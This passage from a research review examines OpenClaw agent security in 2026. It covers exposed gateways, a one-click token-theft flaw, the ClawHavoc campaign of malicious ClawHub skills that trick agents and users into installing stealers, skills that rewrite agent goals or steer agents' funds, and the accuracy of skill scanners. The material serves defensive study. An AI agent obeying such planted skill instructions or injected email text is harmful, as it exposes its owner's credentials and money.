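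| 31 March | 63,070 | Censys | Live installations identified by their responses |

*More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* quotes the figure of 135,000 from SecurityScorecard's live dashboard. New installations could explain part of the jump from 40,214. The dashboard may also have kept counting instances after they went offline, which would inflate the total quickly if instances were as short-lived as the exposed MCP servers that Padilla tracked.

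The evidence that exposure fell steeply is weak. Censys' figure for March is less than half the figure of 135,000 from about six weeks earlier, but the two come from different companies with different methods. Censys' own totals nearly tripled between January and March, although its method may have changed too.

Later figures are much higher. *ASTELD* (2026) repeats a report of more than 500,000 exposed installations, over 15,000 of them open to known attacks that run code. In *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, fanweixiao describes a public list of 605,904 installations, 57% of them in China. That number needs independent confirmation because it is almost ten times Censys' March figure and the article also promotes a hosting product.

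None of these totals is a count of gateways without a login. Censys reported that most of the installations it saw required a token, but it gave no percentage. SecurityScorecard classified 63% of the installations it found as vulnerable and 12,812 as open to remote code execution, but neither figure measures missing logins. It also linked 549 installations to earlier breach activity, but that doesn't show that anyone broke in through OpenClaw.

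OSV's *GHSA-93rg-2xm5-2p9v* (2026) describes a medium-severity flaw that let outsiders read some of the control page's settings without a token, even when the owner had turned on the login.

### CVE-2026-25253

In late January 2026, researchers at the security company DepthFirst found a more serious flaw. A malicious website could steal the user's gateway token and take full control of the gateway after a single click, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. The flaw, CVE-2026-25253, was rated high severity. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.1.29, four days before SecurityWeek published the first public account on 3 February.

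The attack went through the user's own browser, which can reach a gateway that accepts only local connections. That setting was therefore not a reliable defence, and a scan of the internet can't show how many people were at risk.

Many owners of exposed gateways were slow to install the fix. In SecurityScorecard's February data, 78% of installations still had the name Clawdbot or Moltbot. OpenClaw's maintainers renamed the package in the same release that fixed the flaw, so nearly all of these installations, about 31,000, probably lacked both the fix and the mandatory login that came with it.

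### 602 advisories in fifteen weeks

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counted 602 advisories that OpenClaw published on GitHub between 31 January and 15 May 2026. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) had counted 470 by 15 April. The two counts suggest that the pace slowed from about six advisories a day before mid-April to between four and five a day afterwards.

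Some trackers list far fewer OpenClaw security flaws than others. *ASTELD* mentions more than 100 advisories and more than ten published CVEs for the first five months after the agent became popular. It notes that totals depend on how each tracker groups its records. A reader who looks only for CVEs will miss most of the flaws the project has disclosed.

Two-thirds of the 470 advisories concerned three parts of the software. The gateway's main connection accounted for 121, including more critical and high-severity flaws than any other part. Another 119 involved messages arriving from chat apps, and 77 involved the rules that decide which commands the agent may run. In these parts, OpenClaw has to determine whether a request comes from its owner or whether an action is permitted.

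It is harder to establish how quickly the maintainers repair flaws. CVE-2026-25253 took days at most to fix, but it was an unusually serious case. The flaw in the control page's settings was fixed in version 2026.4.22, and the advisory is dated 4 May. Users therefore had about twelve days to update before the details became public, but these dates don't show how long the maintainers had known about the flaw. Measuring repair times properly would require the date of each private report.

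*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* matches 472 of the 602 advisories (78%) to a specific code change. The other 130 may also have been fixed, in changes the paper did not identify.

### What the number of advisories means

The number of advisories partly reflects how many people were looking for vulnerabilities. A coordinated audit in February accounted for 190 advisories. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* attributes another 247, published between March and mid-April, to a larger group of researchers and a more mature disclosure process. Advisories that name a fixed version are also a sign of good maintenance.

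But scrutiny doesn't explain why similar flaws kept appearing. The same analysis traces them to two design habits. Some checks relied on how a command or name was written, so writing it differently could bypass them. Each component also had its own rules about whom to trust, so fixing one left the others unchanged. The speed of development probably made these weaknesses harder to correct, because nobody can carefully review hundreds of proposed changes a day.

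The number of advisories is therefore good evidence that the disclosure process works, but it is a poor way to compare OpenClaw with other agents. The repeated causes are better evidence about the code, and suggest that its early design was weak. A fall in the number of serious flaws found each month, with the same number of researchers looking, would be a convincing sign of improvement.

The February code check concluded that none of the 59 vulnerabilities claimed by outside researchers was exploitable in the version it examined. About 380 more advisories followed between March and mid-May. Some of them may concern newer code, but so many in such a short time show that passing a check of known claims guarantees little about security.

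### Changes to the defaults

OpenClaw's maintainers have steadily tightened the defaults since January.

| Release | Change |
|---|---|
| 2026.1.8 | Unknown people who message the agent need the owner's approval |
| 2026.1.29 | The gateway requires a token, a password or a Tailscale identity |
| 2026.2.22 | Stricter checks on logins and gateway access |
| 2026.3.31 (beta) | Plugin installation stops if the built-in scan fails or finds dangerous code |

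The March beta, described in release notes from OpenClaw (2026), also stopped the gateway from automatically trusting some connections from the same machine. The setup wizard now creates a token even for a gateway that accepts only local connections. The gateway will not start if an owner opens it to other machines without setting up a login. A mode without a login appears again in the current documentation, so the January removal was not permanent, but an owner has to choose that mode.

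Two looser defaults remain. Containers still accept outside connections, which OpenClaw's *Security* presents as a deliberate exception that owners should pair with a login. The case for changing the other default, which lets commands run without approval, is stronger. A login keeps strangers out of the gateway but doesn't stop a prompt injection in an email that the agent reads for its owner. The project's choice has some logic, since approval prompts would interrupt an assistant meant to act alone, but it leaves new users with an agent that can run any command before they have learned what it tends to get wrong.

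### Maintainers and money

Steinberger, who started OpenClaw as a personal project, joined OpenAI in 2026. He wrote on his website, steipete, that OpenAI already sponsored OpenClaw and that he was setting up a foundation for it. The OpenClaw Foundation is now a US nonprofit with full-time staff. According to AI Engineer, Dave Morin chairs the foundation and Steinberger still makes technical decisions.

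The OpenClaw Foundation names OpenAI as a major donor that also supports the project's use of AI models and provides Codex Security, a tool for finding and fixing flaws. Steinberger leads a team inside OpenAI called Claw Labs, which works on improvements that the two organisations share. NVIDIA is another partner, and Red Hat became a sponsor in September 2026, as Watt (2026) announced in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*.

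The foundation describes OpenClaw as open and independent, and OpenAI has committed to supporting it as such. But an OpenAI employee still has considerable influence over the code, which could create a conflict if the interests of the project and the company diverge, for example over support for rival models. The arrangement is still clearly better for security than the situation in January, when a project that had begun as one developer's experiment suddenly had tens of thousands of gateways on the public internet.

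## Malicious skills on the ClawHub registry

Even a well-secured OpenClaw gateway gives no protection against a malicious skill that its owner installs. Most owners get their skills from ClawHub, the agent's public registry. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) audited all 2,857 skills there at the start of February 2026 and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

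### The ClawHavoc campaign

Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub, according to The Hacker News. Li and colleagues report that publishing required only a single SKILL.md file and that no marketplace linked published skills to verified identities. Attackers therefore needed little more than the time to prepare a package, and nobody could tell their accounts from those of ordinary newcomers.

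The skills looked like ordinary tools, and about a third of them were for people who trade or hold cryptocurrency. Each came with instructions to first install another program, which was the malware. Mac users got Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month and which collects saved passwords, browser data and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Windows users got a program that records keystrokes.

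The malicious skills needed only a person or an agent to follow their setup instructions, not a flaw in OpenClaw. A sandbox around the agent would not have protected an owner who installed the program personally. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, a report from the emergency response team of a Chinese security company, suggests that experienced users were vulnerable because they were used to installing extra components for AI tools.

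Of the other six malicious skills, three offered a fake login tool, two contained a backdoor, and one stole the access keys stored in the agent's settings.

Antiy CERT dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 more, 354 of them from one account. Koi disclosed the campaign the next day. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov used an OpenClaw agent to help with the audit, then checked every finding. The Hacker News reports that another group, OpenSourceMalware, also flagged the campaign.

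Koi gave ClawHub a full list of the malicious skills. According to a GitHub notice on 3 February, the relevant skills were gone, but two days later Antiy CERT found 60 packages from one account still available, with 14,285 downloads in total. Downloads don't measure victims, because infection required someone to follow the instructions, and Li and colleagues report that the attackers inflated their download numbers.

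By 16 February, Koi's continued scanning had found 824 malicious skills, and the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The malicious share was 7.7%, down from 11.9% two weeks earlier, although the 824 may include skills that ClawHub had already removed.

### Three audits with very different rates

Two other audits from early 2026 found much lower rates. *ClawdPwned*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, judged 49 of 2,556 ClawHub skills likely to be malicious. Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 from two other registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026).

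| Audit | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |

Koi's rate of malicious skills is about 75 times that of Liu and colleagues, and most of the gap comes from one campaign. Without the 335 ClawHavoc skills, Koi's audit has six malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. One attacker, who imitated well-known brands, also accounts for 54% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. Without that attacker's skills, their count falls to about 72 among 98,295, or 0.07%. With both exclusions, Koi's rate is roughly three times theirs.

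Koi's 11.9% mainly measures the size of one attack at its height, so it can't be applied to other registries or even to ClawHub a month later. The figure still described a real risk on 1 February, when anyone browsing ClawHub could have installed one of the 335. Liu and colleagues collected their skills in January, before the mass uploads to ClawHub, from registries that mostly index skills already on GitHub.

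The audits also required different levels of proof. Liu and colleagues first searched all 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in a sandbox containing fake credentials and watched what it did. At least one alarm went off for 762 of them. Two researchers independently reviewed those 762 and agreed that 157 were malicious.

That method misses some attacks, and Liu and colleagues call their count of 157 a lower bound. They reviewed 413 of the unconfirmed candidates by hand and found that 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. At that rate, the full set of unconfirmed candidates would contain about 78 attacks, raising the total to about 235, or 0.24% of the skills examined. The true number could be higher still, because most of the others in the sample contained triggers that had not fired during the one-minute test.

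Koi's findings are harder to reconcile with those of *ClawdPwned*, because both examined ClawHub when it was about the same size. *ClawdPwned* assessed skills against a general list of ten risks in language-model applications from the security organisation OWASP, whereas Koi traced malware. Timing probably explains more of the difference. An audit that collected its skills just before 31 January, or after the first removals, would have missed most of ClawHavoc.

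Other early counts of malicious ClawHub skills differ just as widely. The security company Snyk confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills, or 1.9%, while Bitdefender reported malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analysed.

### Few publishers and many copies

Antiy CERT reported the highest total, with 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHub's history up to 5 February. This was more than Koi had counted eleven days later, probably mainly because Antiy CERT included packages that ClawHub had already deleted.

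Twelve accounts published all 1,184 malicious packages. One published 677 and another 390, together 90% of the total. Antiy CERT dates the start of mass publication to 31 January, when 386 packages appeared. Most of the rest must have followed within five days, while Koi was publicising the campaign and ClawHub was deleting skills.

In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) found a similar concentration. They gathered 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, including deleted ones recovered from old versions of the files. Fifty accounts had published the skills, and two of those accounts supplied 569 (81%). Fake prerequisites appeared in 607 of the skills. Only twelve attacked the agent itself, for example by rewriting its goals, a kind of attack with no equivalent in older software registries.

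Many of these 703 skills were copies of each other, and only 193 remained after Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) removed duplicates in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*. They reviewed the rest by hand and judged 148 malicious, 19 harmless, and 26 either risky but not malicious or too unclear to classify.

Yang and colleagues also re-examined the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had labelled malicious in their audit. They upheld the label for only 95 and judged 34 harmless. On their stricter reading, the share of malicious skills in that audit falls from 0.16% to 0.10%. Liu and colleagues had cited the registries' removal of all 157 as independent confirmation of their labels. The re-check weakens that argument, because a registry has little reason to keep a doubtful skill online once researchers have reported it as suspected malware.

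The number of malicious packages is therefore a poor guide to the number of attackers, and it doesn't indicate the number of victims. Because a few accounts publish most of a campaign's packages, moderators can remove most of the campaign by banning those accounts, but bans help less when a replacement account needs to be only a week old to publish.

### User reports and automated screening

Steinberger responded to the campaign by adding a way to report skills. Signed-in users can have up to 20 active reports each, and ClawHub automatically hides a skill once more than three people have reported it. This can quickly hide a popular malicious skill, but an obscure one may never have four users who notice a problem and report it.

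ClawHub then introduced automated screening, starting with VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with about 70 antivirus engines. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as it stood at the end of May. The research team comes from the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they were assessing tools that their own organisations run or make.

Three scanners examine each skill. VirusTotal checks for known malware, a set of fixed rules detects dangerous patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses a language model to judge what an agent is instructed to do. Another system, ClawScan, gives their results and the skill's origin and moderation history to an OpenAI model, which issues the registry's verdict.

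On 31 May 2026, these verdicts covered 67,453 skills. ClawScan rated 61.9% clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% (206 skills) malicious. "Suspicious" means a user should review the skill before trusting it. One skill with this rating was a remote control for Roku televisions, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer. It performed its stated function but had control channels that its description did not properly disclose.

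The 206 malicious verdicts aren't directly comparable with Koi's 341. They include tools that break ClawHub's rules without harming the person who installs them, such as one that advertised ways around websites' bot checks. They also leave out everything ClawHub had already deleted. The published verdicts are automated, and Koc and colleagues warn against treating them as ground truth. People have separately confirmed that some skills in the dataset are malicious, but Koc and colleagues did not release those labels.

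### Malicious skills that passed the screening

Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that users could still download despite this screening.

Two of the skills Unit 42 reported, both published on 17 May, repeated the ClawHavoc method of using a fake prerequisite, with new malware and a new server. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other. This is the most worrying of Unit 42's findings, because the screening was a response to the February campaign, in which more than 300 skills had used the same kind of fake prerequisite.

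A third skill delivered Atomic Stealer. The security company JFrog had publicly disclosed the skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May, when VirusTotal rated it clean. Inadequate scanning therefore does not fully explain why it had not been removed.

The other two skills contained no conventional malware, so an antivirus engine has little to detect in either. One gave financial advice but always recommended products through the publisher's affiliate links, which the publisher could change at any time. The other got agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet so that the operator could buy a new token cheaply before anyone else. Some auditors would call the affiliate scheme undisclosed advertising, so a count of malicious skills can depend on how auditors define "malicious".

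After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. On 1 June ClawHub announced a partnership with NVIDIA to help screen skills. Five is a small fraction of the more than 60,000 skills in the registry, but Unit 42 doesn't estimate how many others it missed. Palo Alto Networks also sells Koi's security product, so both the original report and this follow-up come from companies that sell protection against such skills.

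### Rapid growth and little visible review

ClawHub was growing much faster than people could check it. *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang's study of the registry in the first half of 2026, reports 33,399 listings on 20 March and 65,175 on 22 June, an increase of 95%, or about 350 listings a day. Xiong and Zhang reconstructed the March figure from creation dates and an archive, but four ways of identifying a listing gave nearly the same growth.

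Growth then slowed to a net gain of about 130 listings a day between the June count and 14 July, when there were 68,096. All these figures exclude removed listings, and they don't measure how many skills are in active use. Other counts don't match them exactly. For example, Koc and colleagues' total for 31 May is higher than Xiong and Zhang's for three weeks later.

Most skills showed no sign that users had looked at them. In June, 77.86% of listings had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72% had a comment. Even these figures may overstate how many skills users checked, because a star doesn't show that the person who gave it had read the skill.

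Xiong and Zhang searched 64,324 readable skills for signs of twelve sensitive capabilities, such as running commands, using the network or reading credentials, and found at least one in 85.06%. Nearly all the matches came from patterns in the text, so the skills mention these actions but may not perform them or do any harm. Skills without feedback matched 2.3 of the twelve capabilities on average, compared with 2.9 for skills with comments.

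Download counts are no substitute for review either. The most popular tenth of skills received 46.93% of all downloads, while half of all skills had 515 or fewer. Xiong and Zhang tested whether downloads, stars, number of versions and four other simple features predicted which skills would still be listed in July. None did so consistently once they accounted for when the skills were created. Continued listing is a crude outcome, since authors also delete their own work, but the result is a reason not to base a trust score on popularity.

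The registry has also become harder to check from outside. The public GitHub archive of ClawHub's skills went offline sometime between March and June and was still unavailable in mid-July. ClawHub has stopped showing the text of comments. Researchers who want to count deleted malware, as Antiy CERT did, now depend on copies saved earlier.

### When scanners disagree

With little visible human review, ClawHub depends heavily on automated scanners, which often contradict each other. Xiong and Zhang compared a scanner that uses a language model, a rule-based scanner and VirusTotal on the 61,990 skills that all three had rated. The scanners disagreed on whether to flag 23,702 of them (38%). All three flagged only 446 skills, while the language-model scanner alone flagged 15,874.

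Most of those flags were mild. The language-model scanner rated 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious, while VirusTotal rated 4,643 suspicious and 210 malicious. Their ratings therefore differ mostly on which skills deserve caution, and much less on which ones contain malware.

Koc and colleagues found similarly little overlap between scanners in their data and argue that this is useful, because each scanner detects a different kind of danger. Of the skills ClawScan labeled malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector 6.8%. Of those it labeled suspicious, VirusTotal had flagged 12.7% and SkillSpector 75.3%. But ClawScan received the scanners' results before issuing its verdicts, so the verdicts aren't independent evidence that the scanners were right. Xiong and Zhang point out that scanners would also overlap little if they made different mistakes.

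### Scanners against human judgement

Xiong and Zhang checked the scanners' accuracy by having two people with security experience review 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The reviewers worked independently, then settled their disagreements. They decided that 69 of the skills needed a flag. The table gives the scanners' weighted results. Sensitivity is the share of skills needing a flag that the scanner flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that the reviewers agreed with.

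| Scanner | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 67.40% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 50.74% |
| Fixed rules | 21.67% | 74.84% |

Using all three doesn't solve the problem. Among the skills that no scanner had flagged, the reviewers would have flagged an estimated 24.16%.

These percentages apply to a pool of 276 skills, from which Xiong and Zhang drew the 180. To ensure that the reviewers saw exactly the files that the scanners had rated, they kept only skills whose latest version matched an archive from 20 March, file by file. The resulting pool is a non-random 0.4% of the 61,990 skills. It excludes every skill published or updated after 20 March, which was most of the registry. It also excludes any skill that ClawHub had deleted before June, which would include the ClawHavoc skills it had removed.

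The reviewers also flagged skills that weren't malicious if they raised any definite concern that called for human review, including risks to privacy or money. VirusTotal's sensitivity of 25.11% therefore mostly shows that an antivirus service is poor at detecting careless or intrusive skills, which it wasn't designed to find. It doesn't mean that VirusTotal misses three quarters of malware. The sample is small too, so the plausible range for the language-model scanner's sensitivity is wide, from about 53% to 70%.

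Yang and colleagues tested how well scanners detect malice specifically, using 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Other researchers had written most of the malicious skills as test examples. ClawHub's own fixed rules caught only 7.4% of the malicious skills but never blocked a harmless one. SkillSpector caught 69% to 94%, depending on which language model it used, and wrongly blocked 7% to 22% of the harmless skills. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which ClawHub also uses, caught 80% to 88% and wrongly blocked 7% to 14%.

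Detection rates can depend heavily on which skills are tested. Guo and colleagues found that VirusTotal caught 87.9% of their 703 real malicious skills but only 21.6% of their full collection, which was mostly synthetic and covered many more types of attack. Most of the real skills came from the fake-prerequisite campaign, whose malware VirusTotal detected very well. It caught only 9.1% of the 33 real skills that stole credentials in other ways.

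As with tool servers, false alarms are a bigger problem in ordinary use than in these tests. The best scanner that Yang and colleagues tested, a community tool called skill-vetter, caught 93.0% of malicious skills and wrongly blocked 6.3% of harmless ones. If 30 of every 10,000 skills on a registry are malicious, about the share in ClawHub's own verdicts, the scanner would catch 28 of them and wrongly block about 630 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 23 would be correct. It might do somewhat better in practice, since the test included harmless skills that had already misled other researchers.

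In 36% of the false alarms that Yang and colleagues analysed, the scanner flagged a skill's use of credentials or local data. For example, a skill that makes phone calls for its user was blocked for sending its access key to the phone service that issued it, which is how logging in normally works. When AI-Infra-Guard missed a malicious skill, it had usually detected the malicious behaviour but then ruled it out during its own review stage. Rewriting skill-vetter's instructions to address such errors improved its overall score in eight of nine tests, so part of the problem can be fixed with little effort.

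For now, fixed rules that almost never flag a harmless skill can block uploads automatically, even if they catch few malicious ones. The language-model scanners catch far more but are wrong too often to block skills on their own, so they are best used to choose which skills a person should review first. ClawHub would need many reviewers, as its suspicious category alone contained 25,504 skills at the end of May. Koc and colleagues consider running each skill in a sandbox the most accurate test, but acknowledge that this would be difficult for a whole registry.

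## Skills and configuration files copied between repositories

ClawHub can delete a malicious skill from its registry, but it can't delete the copies people have saved elsewhere. Most skills aren't on ClawHub. In *GitSkills*, Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026) found 3,797,117 SKILL.md files in 282,200 public GitHub repositories in July 2026, when ClawHub listed about 68,000 skills. The files contained only 1,877,981 different texts, so 50.5% of them were extra copies. The full number is higher because GitHub's search leaves out inactive repositories and most forks.

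### What a copy leaves behind

A developer who installs a dependency, a package that a program needs, adds its name and usually its version to a list in the project. Automated tools can compare that list with security advisories and propose an update when a fix comes out. Copying a skill or configuration file from another repository adds no such entry, so the project usually has no record of the file's source or version, and no tool notifies the owner when the original changes.

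Copying files between repositories has long been a problem with ordinary code. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) examined 690,500 apparent cases of copying between projects. A record of the origin could be recovered in only 4.3% of them, and the version in 2.0%. More than a quarter of the cases were probably coincidences or generated files, but excluding them would raise the 4.3% to 6% at most. PointCloudLibrary, for example, kept a known flaw for nearly nine years because it had copied code from the compression library zlib and never received zlib's fix.

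Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Registry to Repository* that outdated skills can do more damage than outdated documentation, since an agent may carry out instructions that a person would recognise as wrong. They also found that the new owner had changed details about the skill's source or distribution in 17.6% of the altered copies they sampled. Often the owner had deleted the licence or the author's name, which are among the few clues to a skill's origin.

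### Dating 2.2 million adoptions

GitSkills shows which repositories had a skill in July 2026 but not which had it first. In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) worked this out from the repositories' Git histories, which record when each file first appeared. Seddik counts an adoption whenever a repository acquires a skill and dates it by the first commit containing that skill. If that commit predates the repository, Seddik uses the repository's creation date, because forks and mirrors carry older history. After excluding forks and adoptions dated before October 2025, Seddik had 2,193,119 adoptions.

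Dates alone don't identify the source of a copy, because many repositories may have had the same skill earlier. Seddik infers a source only when one commit adds at least ten skills and a single repository already had at least half of the added skills that existed at the time. Smaller additions count as individual adoptions without a known source.

Some installation tools record where a skill came from, which let Seddik check the method on 1,534 folders. The method's dates were within a week of the recorded dates in 94.6% of cases, but its inferred source matched the recorded one in only 26.7%. The rule favours the repository with the most of the copied skills, usually a large catalogue, even if the developer got them somewhere else. The dates are therefore much more reliable than the links between individual repositories.

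### Why whole catalogues spread

Many skills are kept in catalogues, and copying a whole catalogue is easier than reading through it to choose one skill. Seddik found that developers copy sets of skills into their repositories far more often than single skills. They also preferred sources that others had already copied, so a catalogue with an early lead tended to extend it. This effect was weaker for individual skills.

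A few repositories were the source of almost all the copies that Seddik could trace. Most adoptions led to no further copying, and 64.2% of repositories shared no skill with any other. But one skill, web-design-guidelines, reached 972 repositories over twelve generations of copies. A developer who copies hundreds of skills at once is unlikely to have read them all, so a bad skill can spread without anyone deliberately choosing it.

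The method can't trace someone who copies a single skill, so it may exaggerate the role of catalogues. However, the preference for catalogues that others had already copied remained under nine different settings of the rule.

GitHub stars were almost useless for finding the main sources of copied files. Seddik ranked repositories using data from before April 2026, and those ranked highest by past copies were the source of four times as many later copies as those ranked highest by stars. Most of the top sources without stars were ordinary projects, which a reviewer looking for popular skill collections would probably overlook.

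### Whether copies follow later edits

Seddik found that only 20.9% of skill copies followed a later edit of their source. Gao and colleagues' data give almost the same result by a different method. They matched skills in GitHub projects to skills on the registry skills.sh by name and text, and found 2,462 reused software-engineering skills. About three quarters were nearly identical to the original when people adopted them, and 53% never changed afterwards.

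Of the 1,210 copies whose source changed, about 260 (21%) matched the source's new version. Another 429 had changed in other ways, and about 521 had never changed. Those 521 were 40.2% of all copies that never changed.

Seddik contrasts the 20.9% with a range of 47% to 84% for copied code, from He and colleagues' study of file copying. They traced 17,314 commits that had copied a file with a known vulnerability. The exact repaired file later appeared in the project in 47% of cases, and the vulnerable file had at least changed in 84%, though possibly for an unrelated reason.

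| Study | Copies examined | Share that took up a later change |
|---|---|---|
| Seddik | Skills on GitHub | 20.9%, counting any edit |
| Gao and colleagues | 1,210 reused skills whose source changed | About 21%, counting any edit |
| He and colleagues | 17,314 copies of vulnerable code | 47% to 84%, counting security fixes |

The comparison is unfair to skills in two ways. Seddik counted every edit, and an owner has much less reason to copy a corrected typo than a security fix. Copied code also had more time to receive fixes. In the copied-code study, the median delay between the original fix and the copy's repair, where both could be dated, was 640 days, about twice as long as the skill format had existed when Seddik's data ended. No known study measures how often a security fix to a skill reaches its copies, but the low rate for ordinary edits suggests that many copies would miss one.

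Seddik grouped repositories that held exactly the same version of a skill and found that only 11.1% of changes reached every copy in a group. The odds of a change reaching every copy were about 3.3 times as high when the repositories had the same owner.

People who edit their copies can also introduce new risks. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,126 sets of changes in forks of six popular skill repositories. In 18.6% of them, the fork's owner had added security-sensitive content, mostly in the written instructions, where a review limited to code would miss it. But Seddik compared such additions with the exact version the owner had copied and found that most replaced content of the same kind. Copies did gain the ability to run commands more often than they lost it, mainly because owners switched to another version of the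 skill.

### Which repositories to review first

If a few repositories supply most copies, reviewing those could prevent many risky skills from spreading. To test this, Seddik ranked repositories on their history up to 1 April 2026 and then looked at later adoptions. Seddik simulated an audit by removing every flagged skill from the 100 highest-ranked repositories, along with any later copies that came from them.

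Auditing a well-chosen list of repositories would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of high-risk skills, compared with 0.5% for auditing the 100 most starred repositories. The well-chosen list also did better when Seddik moved the cut-off date a month in either direction. Even a list chosen with hindsight would have prevented only about a quarter of later adoptions, because roughly half involved new skills. Reviewers would usually have a few weeks to act, since a new skill reaches few of its eventual adopters in its first week.

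The simulation assumes that developers who can't get a skill from one repository won't find it in another. It also assumes that reviewers remove every flagged skill, although many are probably harmless. The result is therefore more useful for deciding where reviewers should start than for predicting how much harm they would prevent.

Seddik recommends that platforms distribute references to specific versions of skills instead of copies. But a plain link to somebody else's repository can be hijacked. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found 121 marketplace skills that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub repositories. A stranger could have registered the old account names and supplied different skills to anyone who followed the links. The researchers reserved the names themselves and advised the marketplaces to distribute the files directly. A marketplace that stores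 a fixed snapshot of each version would avoid this problem and could still tell users when a newer one is available.

### Finding altered copies

A search for identical files misses copies that someone has renamed or edited. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillReuse, a tool built to find them. It compares the descriptive fields, the written instructions and the code in each SKILL.md separately, then combines the results into one score. Among 137,470 skills, 66.8% had at least one near-copy, while only 14.6% were redundant exact duplicates.

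The researchers then searched for skills with code patterns associated with known types of weakness, such as SQL injection or passwords written into the code. They found 938 and used SkillReuse to look for near-copies of each, which produced 16,587 links to 6,376 related skills. In 2,676 of the links (16%), the related skill had the same pattern as the original. The paper's introduction describes these 2,676 as skills, but the detailed results count links, and one skill can have several links.

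A registry that removes a dangerous skill could use such links to decide what to check next. The links don't show which skill came first, or even that anyone copied anything, because two authors can write similar instructions independently. The patterns don't prove that a skill is dangerous either. The most common one, in 613 of the 938 skills, was text used to test websites for cross-site scripting, which a legitimate security-testing skill would contain.

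The 66.8% is also less certain than the tool's test results suggest, so the 14.6% is a safer minimum. At the setting used for the count, about 98% of the matches in a benchmark of 300 pairs were correct. But the full search scored about five billion pairs and reported 1.06 million matches. If the tool wrongly matched one unrelated pair in 10,000, about half of those matches would be false, and a benchmark with only 150 unrelated pairs is too small to rule out an error rate that low.

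Zhu and colleagues also identified 22 skills that carried the malware from the ClawHavoc campaign. These skills usually shared their legitimate part with their closest relatives, and only three links led to a skill with the same malware. A registry that deleted every near-copy of a malicious skill would therefore remove many harmless ones.

### How dangerous the copied skills are

Seddik flags a skill if it includes executable files, approves tools in advance or tells the agent to do something risky. A skill that publishes a website might do all three for good reasons, so the flag indicates what a skill can do, not whether its author meant harm. Copying spreads risky skills, but it doesn't seem to spread them more than others, since flagged skills reached fewer repositories than they would have if the flags had been assigned at random (28.6% compared with 41.1%).

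Holzbauer and colleagues give another reason to treat scanner flags with caution. They checked 2,887 cases in which two scanners had flagged a skill to see whether its behaviour made sense in the surrounding GitHub project. For example, a deployment skill that uses the network looks less alarming in a project that deploys software. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

That figure doesn't apply to ClawHub, which the researchers left out of this check because its skills had no GitHub project to compare. An attacker could also build a convincing project around a malicious skill. Two reviewers judged a sample of 18 flagged repositories to be harmless. This supports the general finding, but the sample is too small to reveal a rare, well-disguised attack.

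### Passwords and keys in configuration files

Copying a configuration file also copies any passwords, access keys and permissions in it. The tool server packages it starts can still receive fixes, because the file only points to them.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025. Of these, 2,117 (8.8%) still worked when the company checked them. Some of the others may have worked too, because GitGuardian can't test every type of key. The 24,008 secrets are less than 0.1% of the 28.65 million new secrets the company found on public GitHub that year. GitGuardian doesn't state how many configuration files it searched, so the share of files with a leaked secret is unknown.

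GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such leaks, partly blames official setup guides. Many include instructions to put an access key directly in the settings file, and examples for Postgres servers include a full database address with a username and password. In a web summary of its report, GitGuardian lists Postgres addresses as 14% of the working secrets, second only to Google keys at 19.2%. The Postgres share fits that explanation, but GitGuardian didn't trace the leaks to particular guides.

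*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* offers more direct evidence, on a much smaller scale. The 2025 study found nine GitHub access tokens in 5,659 configurations on the server directory mcp.so. When people list a server, the directory gives them a sample configuration for GitHub's own server. Some misunderstood the sample and filled in their own tokens, even though their servers had nothing to do with GitHub.

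A key can also leak from a file that its owner never meant to share. When a user approves a shell command, Claude Code saves it in a settings file inside the project, and some of these commands contain keys. According to Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys*, developers who publish the project as an npm package can publish this file with it. Lakera, a security company, scanned about 46,500 packages and found the file in 428. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 33 of the files, from 30 packages, contained working credentials.

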